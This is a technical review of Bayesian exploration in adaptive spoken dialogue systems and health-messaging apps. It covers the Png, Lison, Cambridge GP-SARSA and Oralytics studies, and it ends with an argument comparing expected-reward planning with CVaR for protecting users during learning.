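The number of possible combinations of counts grows very quickly. Png and colleagues simulated a wheelchair with 25 possible user intentions and 25 possible observations, which gives 625 counts. Ten observations can be spread over 625 counts in about 2.7 × 10²¹ ways. With six counts, there would be 3,003 ways. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025), a recent restatement of the model, notes that the number of hyperstates is finite if the planning horizon is. Researchers can also reduce an infinite problem to a finite one with a bounded loss of quality, but *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (2014) calls even the reduced problem intractable.

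Png and colleagues therefore kept only the K most probable hyperstates, which can make the system overconfident. Suppose K is 1 and the robot has heard "bedroom" twice. It keeps the bedroom hypothesis, which has a probability of 0.923, and drops the other. It now treats the bedroom as certain and values driving there at 10 points instead of 1.5. A larger K makes such mistakes less likely, but the approximation always drops the least probable hypotheses first. If an action does serious harm only under a dropped hypothesis, the planner leaves that harm out of its calculations.

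The other shortcut was a forward search that skips actions that cannot be the best. The wheelchair has 29 actions and 25 observations, so each further step multiplies the number of branches by 725, and a search three steps deep would have about 381 million. Before following a branch, the search computes an upper limit on its value by adding the largest possible later rewards to the immediate one. In the two-room task, driving before the first request has an expected reward of −45. Two further steps could add at most 20 points, so if the search has already found an action worth more than −25, it can ignore driving. This saves time without discarding the best action, provided that the limit is never below the branch's true value.

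With these shortcuts, the planner still had between one and six seconds for each action, depending on the task. Png and colleagues thought a few seconds might be too slow for most real systems, though they expected faster computers to solve the problem. Doshi and Roy instead replanned between dialogues, so the system could respond within 0.02 seconds during a conversation. Recomputing the policy until it stopped changing took 136 seconds on average. Replanning only in proportion to how much the last dialogue had reduced the uncertainty took 19 seconds, and the rewards were about as good.

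Later planners rely on sampling. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* (2018) describes one that repeatedly draws a hyperstate from the belief and simulates a possible future, favoring actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried. The computation it needs does not depend on the number of states, so it suits a model with unlimited states.

### Rules about how users behave

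If a system keeps a separate count for every parameter, it can learn each one only from that parameter's own data, and users have to put up with its mistakes until it has enough. Designers can shorten that period by building in what they know about how the parameters are related.

Lison tested one way of doing this with a Nao, a small humanoid robot that people told to walk around and carry objects. He recorded eight conversations with eight speakers, about 50 minutes in all, while a hidden person operated the robot. From these recordings he built a simulated user. The task had 11 user intentions and 16 types of user utterance. Together with the context, these made 2,112 possible states, and the robot could choose among 37 actions.

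Lison compared two models of the user. One had a separate distribution for each combination of circumstances, with 228 Dirichlet parameters in total. The other had six if-then rules with 14 parameters in total. In one of his example rules, if the robot asks the user to confirm X and the user wants something else, the user will disagree with probability θ. The designer writes the condition and the system learns θ. The same θ applies whether the misunderstanding was about a walking direction or an object, so what the system learns from one also applies to the other.

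Across 100 simulations, the robot earned higher rewards with both models as it gained experience, but it learned much faster with the rule-based one. Most of that model's parameters reached good values after a few dialogues. Lison gave both models only weak priors, so the advantage came from the structure of the rules rather than better initial guesses. The rule-based model had 14 parameters instead of 228, so each one got about 16 times as much data on average.

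Lison concluded that such a system could in principle learn from live users without any simulator. The evidence is thin, because his simulated users imitated only eight people, and a larger population might break the rules more often. He named experiments with real users as the most important next step.

Rules of this kind change what the system expects users to do, but they also leave the planner free to choose any action. Lison contrasted them with earlier systems in which expert knowledge filtered the actions from outside. His rules protect users only to the extent that better predictions lead to better choices.

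### Tied parameters

Png and colleagues used a simpler structure. If two parameters should have nearly the same value, the designers tie them together, so an observation that bears on one updates the counts of both. In the two-room task, for instance, they assumed that the robot recognises "bedroom" and "bathroom" equally well. They tested tying in 1,000 simulated runs of 100 dialogues each.

In the two-room task, the true accuracy was 0.85 and the robot started with an expected accuracy of either 0.65 or 0.80. Starting at 0.80 earned more reward at first, but after about 10 dialogues the starting point no longer mattered. Tying the parameters sped up learning from both priors. Both priors were too low, though, and a robot that underestimates how well it hears tends to ask too many questions instead of driving to the wrong room. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about priors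 that overestimate accuracy, which are the dangerous ones.

Doshi and Roy's simulation included an overconfident prior. It put the chance of hearing an answer correctly at 70% for open questions and 90% for confirmation questions, while the true figures were 50% and 70%. It also set the penalty for a wrong destination at 50 points, when the true penalty was 500. The system learned from its mistakes and earned more points than one that kept the initial values, but simulated users had to put up with those mistakes.

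In the larger wheelchair test, Png and colleagues set the true error rates from an earlier trial with 15 people. The recogniser correctly identified a distinctive command such as "avoid obstacle" 97% of the time, but Png gives figures of about 32% and 19% for phrases that resembled one another. Tying reduced the number of unknown parameters from 625 to six. A tied system that started from a poor guess of 0.60 learned faster than an untied one that started from a better guess of 0.80. Png and colleagues concluded that knowing the structure matters more than guessing the values accurately.

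It is less clear how well the wheelchair's dialogue system learned. Png and Pineau, in a short conference paper with the same title as the thesis, reported that tied learning reached what they presumed to be the best possible reward, even from poor priors. The longer 2012 article is more cautious, reporting that rewards had not levelled off after 100 dialogues and that a system with the true parameters did much better. A wheelchair's owner would therefore still have an inferior policy after 100 commands.

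Tying also relies on similarity of sound or meaning, which doesn't indicate how harmful a mistake would be. "Drive slowly forward" and "drive slowly backward" are easy to confuse, and confusing them near a staircase could be disastrous. The prior on recognition errors can encode that the two commands are hard to distinguish, but only the reward or a constraint can encode how much mixing them up matters.

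An accurate estimate is useful only if it changes what the system does. One of the simulations concerned a system that prompts people with dementia through the steps of washing their hands. It had 1,080 unknown observation parameters, which tying reduced to 16, and it started with random values for all of them. Learning improved the tied estimates somewhat but did not increase the reward. Png explains in the thesis that even the correct parameters gave no measurable advantage, since a planner using them earned 16.5 points on average and one using random parameters earned 16.9, a difference well within the margin of error.

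This suggests that, before release, designers could draw several sets of parameters from the prior, plan with each, and check whether the resulting policies perform differently. If they do not, there is no reason to expose live users to experiments that would only refine the parameter estimates.

Another simulation was based on 144 recorded dialogues in which people asked for tourist information. The unknown parameters were those of the action "inform". A planner that looked only one step ahead always chose this action and so learned its parameters best. Planners that looked two or three steps ahead mostly chose actions whose results they could observe more reliably. They learned less about "inform" but seemed to earn slightly more reward, though rewards varied so much between runs that the difference is weak evidence.

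### Similar situations and other domains

Tying treats two parameters as either equal or unrelated, while a kernel allows for degrees of similarity. A kernel takes two situations, each paired with a possible action, and returns a number for how strongly their values are expected to vary together. Gašić and Young's Gaussian-process method used a kernel in its prior on the Q-function. Suppose a kernel sets the correlation between an action's values in two situations at 0.8, and the prior is equally uncertain about both values. If the action turns out to be worth 5 points more than expected in one situation, the estimate for the other rises by 4 points and its variance falls by 64%.

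A system with a suitable kernel needs to make fewer mistakes in each new situation. But an unsuitable kernel gives the system false confidence. If the kernel rates a question about opening hours and one about medicine doses as similar because they are worded alike, success with the first will make the system more willing to answer the second.

Ross and colleagues note that developers may also have data from earlier tasks that can guide the choice of prior. The simplest method is to use the old posterior as the new prior. Suppose a robot has heard 850 of 1,000 requests correctly in one home, then moves to a noisier one, where its true accuracy is 70%. It hears 70 of the first 100 requests there correctly. If it kept all the old counts, its estimate would be 83.6%, and it would still act with too much confidence. If it kept the 85% success rate but gave the old data the weight of only ten observations,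 its estimate would be 71.4%.

The right weight depends on how much homes differ from one another. A developer could estimate this variation with records from twenty homes, but not with records from a single home, however much data it provides. If the only records come from the old home, and it was quieter than most, a small weight is more prudent.

Some knowledge transfers to a new domain more easily than the rest. Lison's rule about confirmation questions doesn't mention robots or objects, so a system that books hotels could use it and start from the value of θ that the robot had learned. The harm that a mistake causes is specific to the new domain, but according to *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018), Bayes-adaptive models typically assume that the designer has chosen the reward function and that it is known. A system that uses such a model learns how often it makes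 a mistake, but not how much the mistake matters to users.

### Early tests with people

These experiments by Lison and by Png and colleagues used only simulated users, even where the error rates or dialogues came from real people. Png reports that Atrash and Pineau's 2009 Bayesian method for adapting the same wheelchair to its user did rely on a human operator, who indicated the right action.

Doshi and Roy tested their system on a robotic wheelchair with five destinations, though the chair did not drive anywhere, to save time. They put a prior on the rewards as well as on the error rates, and the user scored the system through a screen on the chair. The designers had programmed in one keyword for each destination, but the user often called the parking lot "the deck", which was not one of them. A system that did not learn took nine turns to identify the destination in one such request, after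 announcing that it was going to the wrong building. The learning system came to associate the word with the parking lot and needed only a question and a confirmation.

In a trial of 36 dialogues with one user, the average reward was −16.9 without learning and 37.2 with it. When the destination was the parking lot, the average rose from −187.7 to 49.1, but for the information desk it fell from 39.0 to −35.8. Doshi and Roy attributed the fall to a single very bad dialogue. Only six of the dialogues concerned the information desk, so the drop may be chance. In a second trial, which used speech recognition throughout, learning raised the average from 45.0 to 55.9, and the information desk improved most. Doshi and Roy called these tests anecdotal, and the tests had too few users to show how often learning makes service worse for some users while the average improves.

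## Exploration guided by the posterior, in simulation and with live users

Png and colleagues' planner worked out what an experiment was worth by searching through possible futures, which took seconds per action even in small tasks. Engineers at Cambridge University built telephone systems with a method that was fast enough for live calls. They put the posterior on the value of each action instead of on the error rates, and used its width to decide when an action was worth trying.

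### A mean and a variance for every action

The Cambridge systems used GP-SARSA, which combines the SARSA algorithm with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Here the function is Q, so each action in each belief state has a normal distribution over its value. The mean is the system's estimate of that value, and the variance measures how uncertain the estimate is.

Gašić and Young set all the means to zero before the first dialogue. The rest of the prior was the kernel, which multiplies the similarity of two beliefs by the similarity of two actions:

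k((b, a), (b′, a′)) = k_B(b, b′) × k_A(a, a′)

For actions, they used 1 if the two were the same and 0 if they differed. A successful confirmation therefore raised the estimates for confirming in similar situations, without directly changing the estimates for other actions. For the continuous features of the belief they used

k_B(b, b′) = p² exp(−‖b − b′‖² / 2σ_k²)

with p = 4 and σ_k = 5. The first number is the standard deviation of each value under the prior. The second sets how fast the correlation falls as two beliefs move apart: it is 0.61 at a distance of 5 and 0.14 at a distance of 10.

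The system observes rewards, never Q-values. GP-SARSA treats each reward as a noisy reading of the difference between two successive values:

r = Q(b, a) − γ Q(b′, a′) + noise

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior for any action in any belief:

mean = kᵀHᵀ (HKHᵀ + σ²HHᵀ)⁻¹ r

variance = k((b, a), (b, a)) − kᵀHᵀ (HKHᵀ + σ²HHᵀ)⁻¹ Hk

In these formulas, r is the list of all rewards so far, K holds the kernel values between every pair of past turns, and k holds the kernel values between those turns and (b, a). H is a matrix that links each turn to the next, and σ is the noise's standard deviation, which Gašić and Young set to 5.

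Suppose the first call lasts two turns. The system asks what food the caller wants, then names a restaurant, and the call succeeds. With 20 points for success and one point off per turn, the rewards are −1 and 19. For a finished call with γ = 1, the formulas are equivalent to treating the total reward from each turn onwards as a noisy observation of that turn's value. The observed values are 18 for asking and 19 for naming a restaurant.

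If we leave out the discrete features of the belief, the mean for naming a restaurant rises from 0 to 19 × 16 / (16 + 25), or 7.4, and its standard deviation falls from 4 to 3.1. For the same action in a belief at a distance of 5, the mean rises to 4.5 and the standard deviation falls to 3.7. Actions the system has not taken keep a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4.

The full procedure is a loop.

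1. In the current belief, compute the mean and variance for each action and choose one with an exploration rule.
2. Carry out the action and observe the reward and the new belief.
3. Choose the next action in the same way.
4. Update the means and variances with the reward.
5. Return to step 2, or, if the dialogue has ended, keep the posterior and wait for the next caller.

The variance formula does not contain the rewards. If the system has tried two actions equally often in the same belief, their variance is the same, even if one always works and the other works half the time. Gašić and Young pointed out this weakness. The matrix used in the calculation gains a row with every turn, and the time needed to invert it grows with the cube of its size, so the system keeps only a set of representative turns. This approximation makes the weakness worse because it can produce overconfident estimates.

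### What the prior contained

A kernel can let success with an action in one situation lower the estimated value of that action in another. *Online adaptation of dialogue systems* (Jurčíček, Gašić and colleagues, 2011) reprints a test with a simulated voicemail service that had to save or delete a message. The right choice earned 10 points and the wrong one lost 100. One of the kernels gave opposite beliefs a negative correlation, which was −0.90 between being 90% sure that the caller wanted to save the message and being 90% sure that the caller wanted to delete it. When saving went well in the first case, the estimated value of saving fell in the second, before the system had ever saved a message against a caller's wishes.

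With this kernel, the learner came close to the best possible policy in 400 dialogues, well ahead of the other kernels. The researchers did not use it in their tourist-information system, because an unsuitable action there lowered the reward but rarely reversed it.

The prior in the live systems was much less informative about harm. It gave every action a mean of zero, so the first callers got actions chosen at random. After an action failed and its mean dropped below zero, every untried action looked better than it, including actions that any designer would have known were useless at that point in a call.

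Designers could have prevented some of this through their choice of prior means. If they had given a useless action a prior mean of −20 and a standard deviation of 4, a system with a decent alternative would almost never have tried it. Gašić and Young note that a Gaussian process can include this kind of prior knowledge, but they relied on the kernel instead.

### Four rules applied to one choice

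The harm to callers depends on how the system uses the posterior means and variances. Suppose that in some belief state the posterior gives action A a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and action B a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 4. The system has nine other actions, with low and fairly certain values. The table shows how often the system takes B under different rules, including the older Cambridge rule, which explores by taking the most uncertain action.

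| Rule | How it compares the actions | Share of turns on which it takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | Picks any of the 11 actions on 10% of turns | 0.9% |
| Most uncertain action, ε = 0.1 | Picks the widest distribution on 10% of turns | 10% |
| Thompson sampling | Draws one value for each action | 0.8% |
| Upper confidence, mean plus 1 deviation | A scores 6, B scores −1 | 0% |
| Upper confidence, mean plus 4 deviations | A scores 9, B scores 11 | 100% |
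| Lower bound, mean minus 1 deviation | A scores 4, B scores −9 | 0% |

Under Thompson sampling, the difference between the two draws has a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of √(1² + 4²), or 4.1. B's draw is higher 0.8% of the time, which is hardly better than epsilon-greedy, but the two rules differ more once B has been tried. If B earns −5, as expected, its standard deviation falls from 4 to 3.1, and Thompson sampling then chooses it on 0.1% of turns. After a second −5, the share falls to 0.02%. If B kept earning −5 and A's estimate stayed the same, Thompson sampling would choose B about three times in 10,000 turns, compared with about 91 times for epsilon-greedy unless someone lowered ε.

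A surprisingly good result has the opposite effect. If the first trial of B earns 15 points, B's estimated mean rises to 2.8, and Thompson sampling chooses it on 25% of turns. This is useful if B really is good, but if the first result was luck, several more callers will receive a bad action before the estimate comes down again.

The upper-confidence rule depends heavily on the size of its bonus. It avoids B when the bonus is below 3.3 deviations and takes it every time when the bonus is larger. With a bonus of 4 deviations, one result of −5 lowers B's score from 11 to 7.5, and the system goes back to A. Daubigney and colleagues used a bonus of 12 deviations, which would give B a score of 43 and A a score of 17. They tuned that number to the deviations in their own system, so their system may not have been this reckless. But a designer who copied it into a system with wider deviations would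 get a very different amount of exploration.

Only the lower-bound rule penalizes uncertainty. It never selects B, however large the deduction. It would also reject an action with a mean of 4 and a deviation of 4, which has a 40% chance of being better than A. The system would then never learn whether that action is better, because it would never try it. A system with this rule needs a prior that already contains a good action, or it may settle on the first one that works passably.

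The Cambridge version of Thompson sampling drew new values at every turn instead of keeping one draw for a whole dialogue. Gašić and Young note that the system will therefore switch at random between two actions whose distributions overlap. They also multiplied the standard deviations by 3 during training. Without this scaling, the system learned quickly but settled on a worse policy, partly because its estimates were overconfident. The drawback is that the system more often takes actions that look worse. In the example, tripling both deviations raises the share of turns on which Thompson sampling takes B from 0.8% to 21%.

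### Tests on simulated users

In 2011, Daubigney and colleagues tested the upper-confidence rule and a close relative on a simulated tourist-information service with a 10% speech-understanding error rate. The second rule replaced the bonus of 12 deviations with one based on the variance:

bonus = β σ² / (β₀ + σ²)

with β = 1,000 and β₀ = 100. This bonus can never exceed β, however uncertain the action. They compared both rules with the one that takes the most uncertain action, which they allowed to explore on 10% of turns at first and less often as training went on.

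The new rules needed about 150 dialogues to reach the policy quality that the old rule reached after about 600. In a live service, about 450 fewer people would use the system before it reached that quality. This advantage is unlikely to be luck, because each point on the curves for the trained policies is an average over 100 policies, each tested on 1,000 dialogues. During training, the new rules earned about 12 points per dialogue, against 10 for the old rule. The plain upper-confidence rule consistently did better than its variant.

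Daubigney and colleagues said rewards were higher because the new rules spared users bad experiments. Their figures are consistent with this but do not show it directly. They did not report how many dialogues went badly or how badly, and an average reward of 12 can include a few very poor conversations.

They also saw a practical advantage in not having to decide when to switch exploration off. They thought the system could resume exploring if users changed their behaviour, because its confidence intervals would widen. That should work if the new behaviour leads to unfamiliar belief states. If users only start to react differently in familiar belief states, the variance stays low, because it does not depend on the rewards.

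Gašić and colleagues used 1,000 simulated training sessions to compare Thompson sampling with an older rule that takes the most uncertain action. Rewards varied less between sessions with Thompson sampling, and they concluded that it lowered the risk of bad actions during learning. However, they measured these rewards by pausing training after every 200 dialogues to test the policy, with exploration switched off for the older rule. The results show that Thompson sampling less often produces a poor policy at a given stage, but they don't measure what users experience between tests.

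Gašić and Young later compared Thompson sampling with epsilon-greedy, a more relevant baseline. Their best version of Thompson sampling was clearly ahead during training but had only a small advantage afterward, so it would mainly benefit people who use the system while it is learning. None of these experiments compared Thompson sampling with the upper-confidence rule, so they don't show which of the two is better for users.

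### Two trials with paid callers

In the live trial of 2011, Gašić and colleagues recruited 252 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to call a system that used Thompson sampling and updated its policy after every call. Each person could do up to 40 tasks, such as finding a pub that allowed children and had a television, and getting its address, phone number and postcode. At the end of each call, they pressed 1 if they thought they had succeeded and 0 if not. The system chose among eleven actions and had not been trained on simulated users.

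On 29 May, an early caller asked for a pub with a television, and the system named one. When the caller asked whether it allowed children, the system gave the pub's phone number. The caller asked again, and the system asked whether they were looking for something with children. They said yes, and the system asked if it could help with anything else. When the caller said goodbye, the system asked them to confirm that they were looking for a French restaurant. The caller had to say goodbye again and never learned whether the pub allowed children. On 4 June, another caller with a similar request got a suitable pub and all its details within a few turns.

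After 680 calls, the learner's success rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of a policy trained on a simulator that had taken several person-years to build. But the comparison used a moving average of 400 calls for the learner and 466 calls for the simulator-trained policy, and with samples of this size a true difference of almost 5 percentage points could easily go undetected.

The trial continued to 2,960 calls, which makes a rough estimate of the cost possible.

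| Policy | Calls | Rated successful by the caller | All requested information given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 114 | 36.3% | 17.7% |
| Learning from callers | 2,960 | 76.9% | 53.8% |
| Trained on a simulator | 466 | 85.7% | 63.7% |

If the simulator-trained policy had taken all 2,960 calls and kept its success rate, callers would have reported about 260 fewer failed calls. By the stricter measure in the last column, about 290 more calls would have delivered all the requested information. Learning from live users therefore led to roughly one extra failure for every ten or eleven calls. Speech recognition made slightly more errors during the learning trial, which may explain some of the difference. Some of the failures came during a later dip in performance, which the researchers traced mainly to unreliable ratings.

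*On-line policy optimisation of Bayesian spoken dialogue systems via human interaction* (Gašić, Breslin and colleagues, 2013) reports a second trial with a more complex system. Its policy used 129 features of the belief instead of four and chose among 16 actions. To avoid the earlier trouble with ratings, the system learned only from calls in which the rating agreed with an automatic check against the assigned task, which left 1,081 of the first 1,274 calls. This time the learning curve was smooth, and the policy reached the performance of one trained on 10,000 simulated dialogues.

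After 1,000 dialogues, this run produced a policy that succeeded in 96.8% of 410 test calls, compared with 93.5% and 91.2% for the two policies trained on a simulator. Its lead was about two standard errors over the better of those two and more than three over the other. It also earned more reward per call (13.4 points, compared with 12.5 and 11.6).

The 96.8% measures the service people got after training. During training, the system started from the same uninformative means as in 2011 and used the tripled deviations, which it dropped for the test. The published learning curve averages 400 calls at a time, so it doesn't show the first 50 calls separately, and those were probably the worst.

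Each live trial also followed a single learning run. Gašić and Young observed that a few lucky early choices can lead to very good performance, while unlucky ones slow learning. In simulation, they repeated the training ten times with different random numbers to account for this. Nobody repeated the live trials, so they show that a system can learn acceptably from about a thousand calls, but not how often it would fail to do so.

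### Customers with a real problem

The callers in Cambridge's trials had agreed to take part, were paid for their time, and had no plans to go to a pub, so a wrong answer wasted only a few minutes. Wrong answers matter more to people who call a service for their own reasons, and a few confusing turns may be enough to make them hang up.

The nearest evidence comes from France Telecom's 1013+ telephone service, which booked technicians for people whose landline had failed. In October 2009, the company let the service learn from its customers. The learning algorithm was not Bayesian, and the service had far less freedom than the Cambridge systems. Developers wrote a few acceptable alternatives, and the service learned which to use. For example, it could offer an appointment or ask the customer to suggest one, and it could refer to itself as "I", as "we" or not at all.

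Even with these limits, the trained system did much better than the untrained one. In research collected by Jurčíček and colleagues, 51% of callers got an appointment while the system chose at random, and about 36% had to be passed to a human operator. After learning, the figures were 70% and about 20%. By subtraction, the share who got neither fell from about 13% to about 10%. Most callers who didn't get an appointment from the untrained system were therefore still passed to an operator who could help.

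Customers went through some of the poor performance of early learning twice, because each of the company's servers learned separately. When the company added new servers on the twentieth day, they started from scratch, and the average score dropped noticeably before recovering. The company could have avoided this drop by copying what the first servers had learned, which in Bayesian terms means using the old posterior as the new prior. That prior would have been a good one because the new servers handled the same task and eventually reached the same solution.

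None of these studies measured harm to unpaid users. France Telecom counted appointments and transfers, which are useful proxies, but did not report what happened to customers who hung up with their telephone line still not working, or how many gave up on the service.

### Thompson sampling in health apps

More recent evidence from live participants comes from apps that send health messages. These apps only decide whether to send a message, and they are not dialogue systems. They are still useful tests of Bayesian exploration, because people use them at home for weeks and the researchers publish how the learning went.

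*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease. From September 2023 to July 2024, 79 dental patients in Los Angeles each used it for 70 days with an electric toothbrush that recorded how they brushed. Twice a day, an hour before the person's usual brushing time, the algorithm decided whether to send an encouraging prompt. The reward reflected brushing quality and was corrected for each prompt's later effects, since people start to ignore messages that come too often.

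The algorithm used the time of day, the person's recent brushing, the number of recent prompts and whether they had opened the app the day before to estimate how much a prompt would help. It gave each feature a weight, and the prior over all the weights was a normal distribution. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), the designers could draw on expert advice and on ROBAS 2, an earlier study that tracked 32 people's brushing for 28 days. ROBAS 2 sent no messages, so its data could show how people normally brush but not how they respond to a prompt. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) mentions a further precaution, a pilot with ten participants in spring 2023.

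Every Sunday the algorithm updated one posterior with the data from all participants. The first participants therefore depended on the prior alone until the first update, and later ones could receive up to 14 decisions from the same posterior. To make each decision, the algorithm calculated

probability of a prompt = E[ρ(f(s)ᵀβ)]

where f(s) lists the features of the person's situation, β holds their weights, and the average is over the posterior for β. The product f(s)ᵀβ is the estimated advantage of sending a prompt. In ordinary Thompson sampling, ρ jumps from 0 to 1 as the advantage passes zero, so the formula gives the probability that a prompt is better than silence. Oralytics used a smooth curve instead, so a small change in the estimate could not swing the decision from one extreme to the other. The designers wanted a repeat of the trial to produce similar policies.

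The researchers also set limits on the probabilities. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff checked whether the probabilities stayed within those limits and whether anyone received an unreasonable number of prompts. They found no breach. The researchers had also prepared fallbacks for software faults and needed them several times.

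An upper limit of this kind, set below 100%, ensures that the algorithm sometimes sends nothing, but a lower limit above zero means that people who don't benefit from the prompts will still receive some. That is a minor nuisance when the prompt is about toothbrushing, but a dialogue system could not reasonably guarantee that every possible reply goes to a minimum share of its users.

Trella and colleagues (2024) then tested whether the algorithm had learned anything, since noise alone can move a posterior steadily in one direction. They built a simulation of the trial from 72 participants' data, removed any effect of prompts in the situation they were studying, and ran it 500 times. If the real posterior had moved much further than the simulated ones, chance was an unlikely explanation.

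They examined 16 situations and highlighted three. The algorithm had learned that an evening prompt helped if the person had been brushing for only about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It had also learned that a morning prompt did not help if the person already brushed for about 100 seconds, had received more prompts and had opened the app. The third situation was a morning prompt to a poor brusher who had not opened the app. Here the posterior had moved towards sending prompts, but it had moved just as far in simulations where prompts had no effect, so chance had shifted the algorithm's decisions about these people.

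The simulation also compared one shared posterior with a separate one for each person. Sharing raised the average brushing score slightly, from 69.4 to 69.7, but had no detectable benefit for the people who brushed worst. At the 25th percentile of participants, the scores were 43.02 and 43.05, a difference well within the margin of error.

Trella and colleagues left the analysis of health outcomes to a later publication. Every participant had the learning algorithm, so the trial had no control group for testing whether the learning improved brushing. The researchers planned a second, randomised phase to begin in spring 2025.

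The 2026 paper on monitoring also covers MiWaves, an app meant to help people aged 18 to 25 use less cannabis. In spring 2024, 122 participants used it for 30 days each, and its algorithm updated its estimates every day. The algorithm was rewarded for how much people engaged with the app and its messages, so it could do well without anyone using less cannabis. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants but the algorithm's records weren't updated, and one participant received the decision meant for another. Staff fixed the fault within a day.

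The monitoring in both trials looked for technical failures of this sort. Trella and colleagues explicitly excluded bad starting values and changes in the population from their definition of a learning fault. If a poor prior had led the algorithm to send prompts to the wrong people, the checks would not have detected it as long as the probabilities and the number of prompts stayed within their limits.

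## Whether the best expected reward is safe enough

The Oralytics researchers added probability limits, monitoring and fallbacks to a Bayesian learner. One could argue that a learner that plans well enough needs none of these safeguards. For example, the robot with two destinations was cautious without a separate rule.

A Bayes-adaptive planner evaluates actions whose effects it doesn't know by averaging each plan's total reward over its posterior. It takes a risk only if the expected benefit, including the value to later users of what it learns, exceeds the expected loss. No other policy has a higher expected reward under the same prior, so a separate safety mechanism would make a difference only when it forced the system onto a plan with a lower expected reward. If the reward already includes every harm at its proper weight, that plan is worse for users on average.

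The argument has five premises.

1. The prior is sound.
2. The reward counts every harm.
3. Expected reward is the right quantity to maximise.
4. The planner finds the best plan or comes close to it.
5. The system learns from each user before it serves the next one.

Even with a sound prior and a complete reward, each of the other three can fail.

### A reply that helps 98% of the time

Suppose a system has a reply known to be worth 0.5 points to each user. Under its posterior, a new reply is worth 3 points with probability 98% and −100 points with probability 2%. The new reply has an expected value of 0.94, so a planner that maximises expected reward chooses it. But its mean value over the worst 5% of cases is −38.2, because those cases consist of the 2% in which the user loses 100 points and another 3% in which the user gains 3.

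A defender of expected reward can answer that the penalty of −100 should already reflect how bad the harm is. If designers find the new reply unacceptable, they have set the penalty too low. At −300, the reply's expected value would be −3.06, and the planner would reject it without any special treatment of bad cases.

This answer is convincing when the same person gains and loses, as the owner of a wheelchair does over several years. In a public service, the gains and losses go to different people. If the new reply harms a random 2% of 10,000 users, about 200 people lose 100 points so that each of the others can get 2.5 points more than from the known reply. Whether that is acceptable is a question of fairness, and adding up the points already assumes that gains to some users can make up for losses to others.

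Expected reward is also very sensitive to the estimated probability of the rare outcome. Here the better choice changes once the chance of harm passes 2.43%. Designers would need records of about 4,000 past uses to estimate a 2% risk precisely enough to rule out a risk above that threshold, and they are unlikely to have so many for a reply that nobody has tried.

### Serving many users at once

A 2% chance of harm can mean that the reply harms a random 2% of the people who receive it. It can also mean that there is a 2% chance the reply harms everyone who receives it, for example because it contains an out-of-date emergency number, and a 98% chance it harms no one. The two risks are equal for a single user, but only the second lets the system learn something from the first user that protects later users.

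The table shows the second case for 10,000 users. It assumes that any harm is visible at once and that the system then goes back to the known reply.

| How the system replies | Expected total reward | Users harmed if the new reply is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Known reply to everyone | 5,000 | 0 |
| New reply, one user at a time | 29,498 | 1 |
| New reply, 100 users at a time | 29,299 | 100 |
| New reply to everyone at once | 9,400 | 10,000 |

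The argument for maximizing expected reward works well when the system serves users one at a time, since one person bears a 2% risk and nearly everyone else benefits. When the system has to serve all 10,000 at once, it cannot learn anything in time to help them. The planner still gives everyone the new reply, because its total expected reward is 9,400, compared with 5,000 for the alternative.

The planner would also skip a small trial if the other users had to get the known reply in the meantime. Suppose a second group of 10,000 users will arrive after the first. Giving the new reply to the whole first group has an expected total of 38,900 points over both groups. Testing it on one member of the first group and giving the rest the known reply has an expected total of 34,500. The planner therefore gives the new reply to the whole first group, for an expected gain of 4,400 points, even though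 this means a 2% chance of harming 10,000 people instead of one.

Slow feedback has the same effect as serving people at the same time, because the system keeps giving the harmful reply to new users until it learns of the first harm. The problem is milder when several systems learn separately, as France Telecom's servers did. They did not share what they learned, so a bad reply would have had to harm a caller on each server before that server stopped giving it.

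Companies often limit exposure to a change by releasing it to a growing share of users. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, proposed an algorithm that uses the posterior to choose that share. Designers set a limit on the harm the experiment may do, and at each stage the algorithm admits only as many users as keep the probability of reaching that limit low.

In the example, suppose the budget is 1,000 points and the designers accept a 1% chance of exhausting it. The 2% risk is above that tolerance, so the first group can have only about ten members. If the designers accepted a 5% chance instead, the budget would not limit the first group at all. A budget of this kind therefore protects people from an unlikely disaster only if the tolerance is smaller than the disaster's probability.

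### Plans that leave out the rare case

The argument also assumes that the system can find the best plan, but practical planners use approximations, and the common ones tend to leave out improbable harms first. If a planner keeps only the most probable hypotheses, as the wheelchair's planner did, and drops the one with 2% probability, it values the new reply at 3 points instead of 0.94.

Random sampling can have the same result. If a reply is bad in about 2% of possible futures, a planner that samples 25 futures has a 60% chance of drawing none in which the reply is bad. With 100 futures, the chance is still 13%. Designers can make the planner sample harmful cases more often and correct for this when it averages, but they first have to know which cases those are.

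Thompson sampling differs even further from the planner in the argument, because it does not calculate expected reward over the posterior. It draws one possible world from the posterior and takes the best action for that world. In 98% of draws the new reply is harmless, so the system gives it, however large the possible harm is. If the harm subtracted 10 million points instead of 100, a planner that maximised expected reward would not try the reply even once for the benefit of 10,000 users, but Thompson sampling would still try it 98% of the time. The Cambridge trials and Oralytics used versions of Thompson sampling, so their results don't test the planner that the argument describes.

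### Planning for the worst share of outcomes

The figure of −38.2 is the new reply's conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at a level of 5%. It is the mean over the worst share α of outcomes. If Z is the total reward, and VaR_γ(Z) is the lowest value z such that the chance of getting z or less is at least γ, then

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_γ(Z) dγ

At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary expected value, and as α approaches zero it approaches the worst possible outcome. CVaR also equals the expected reward after an imaginary adversary has raised the probabilities of bad outcomes, making no outcome more than 1/α times as likely. At α = 0.05, the adversary can multiply the 2% chance of harm by 20, to 40%, and the expected reward is again 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 100 = −38.2. By this criterion, the new reply is better than the known one only if its original chance of harm is below 0.12%.

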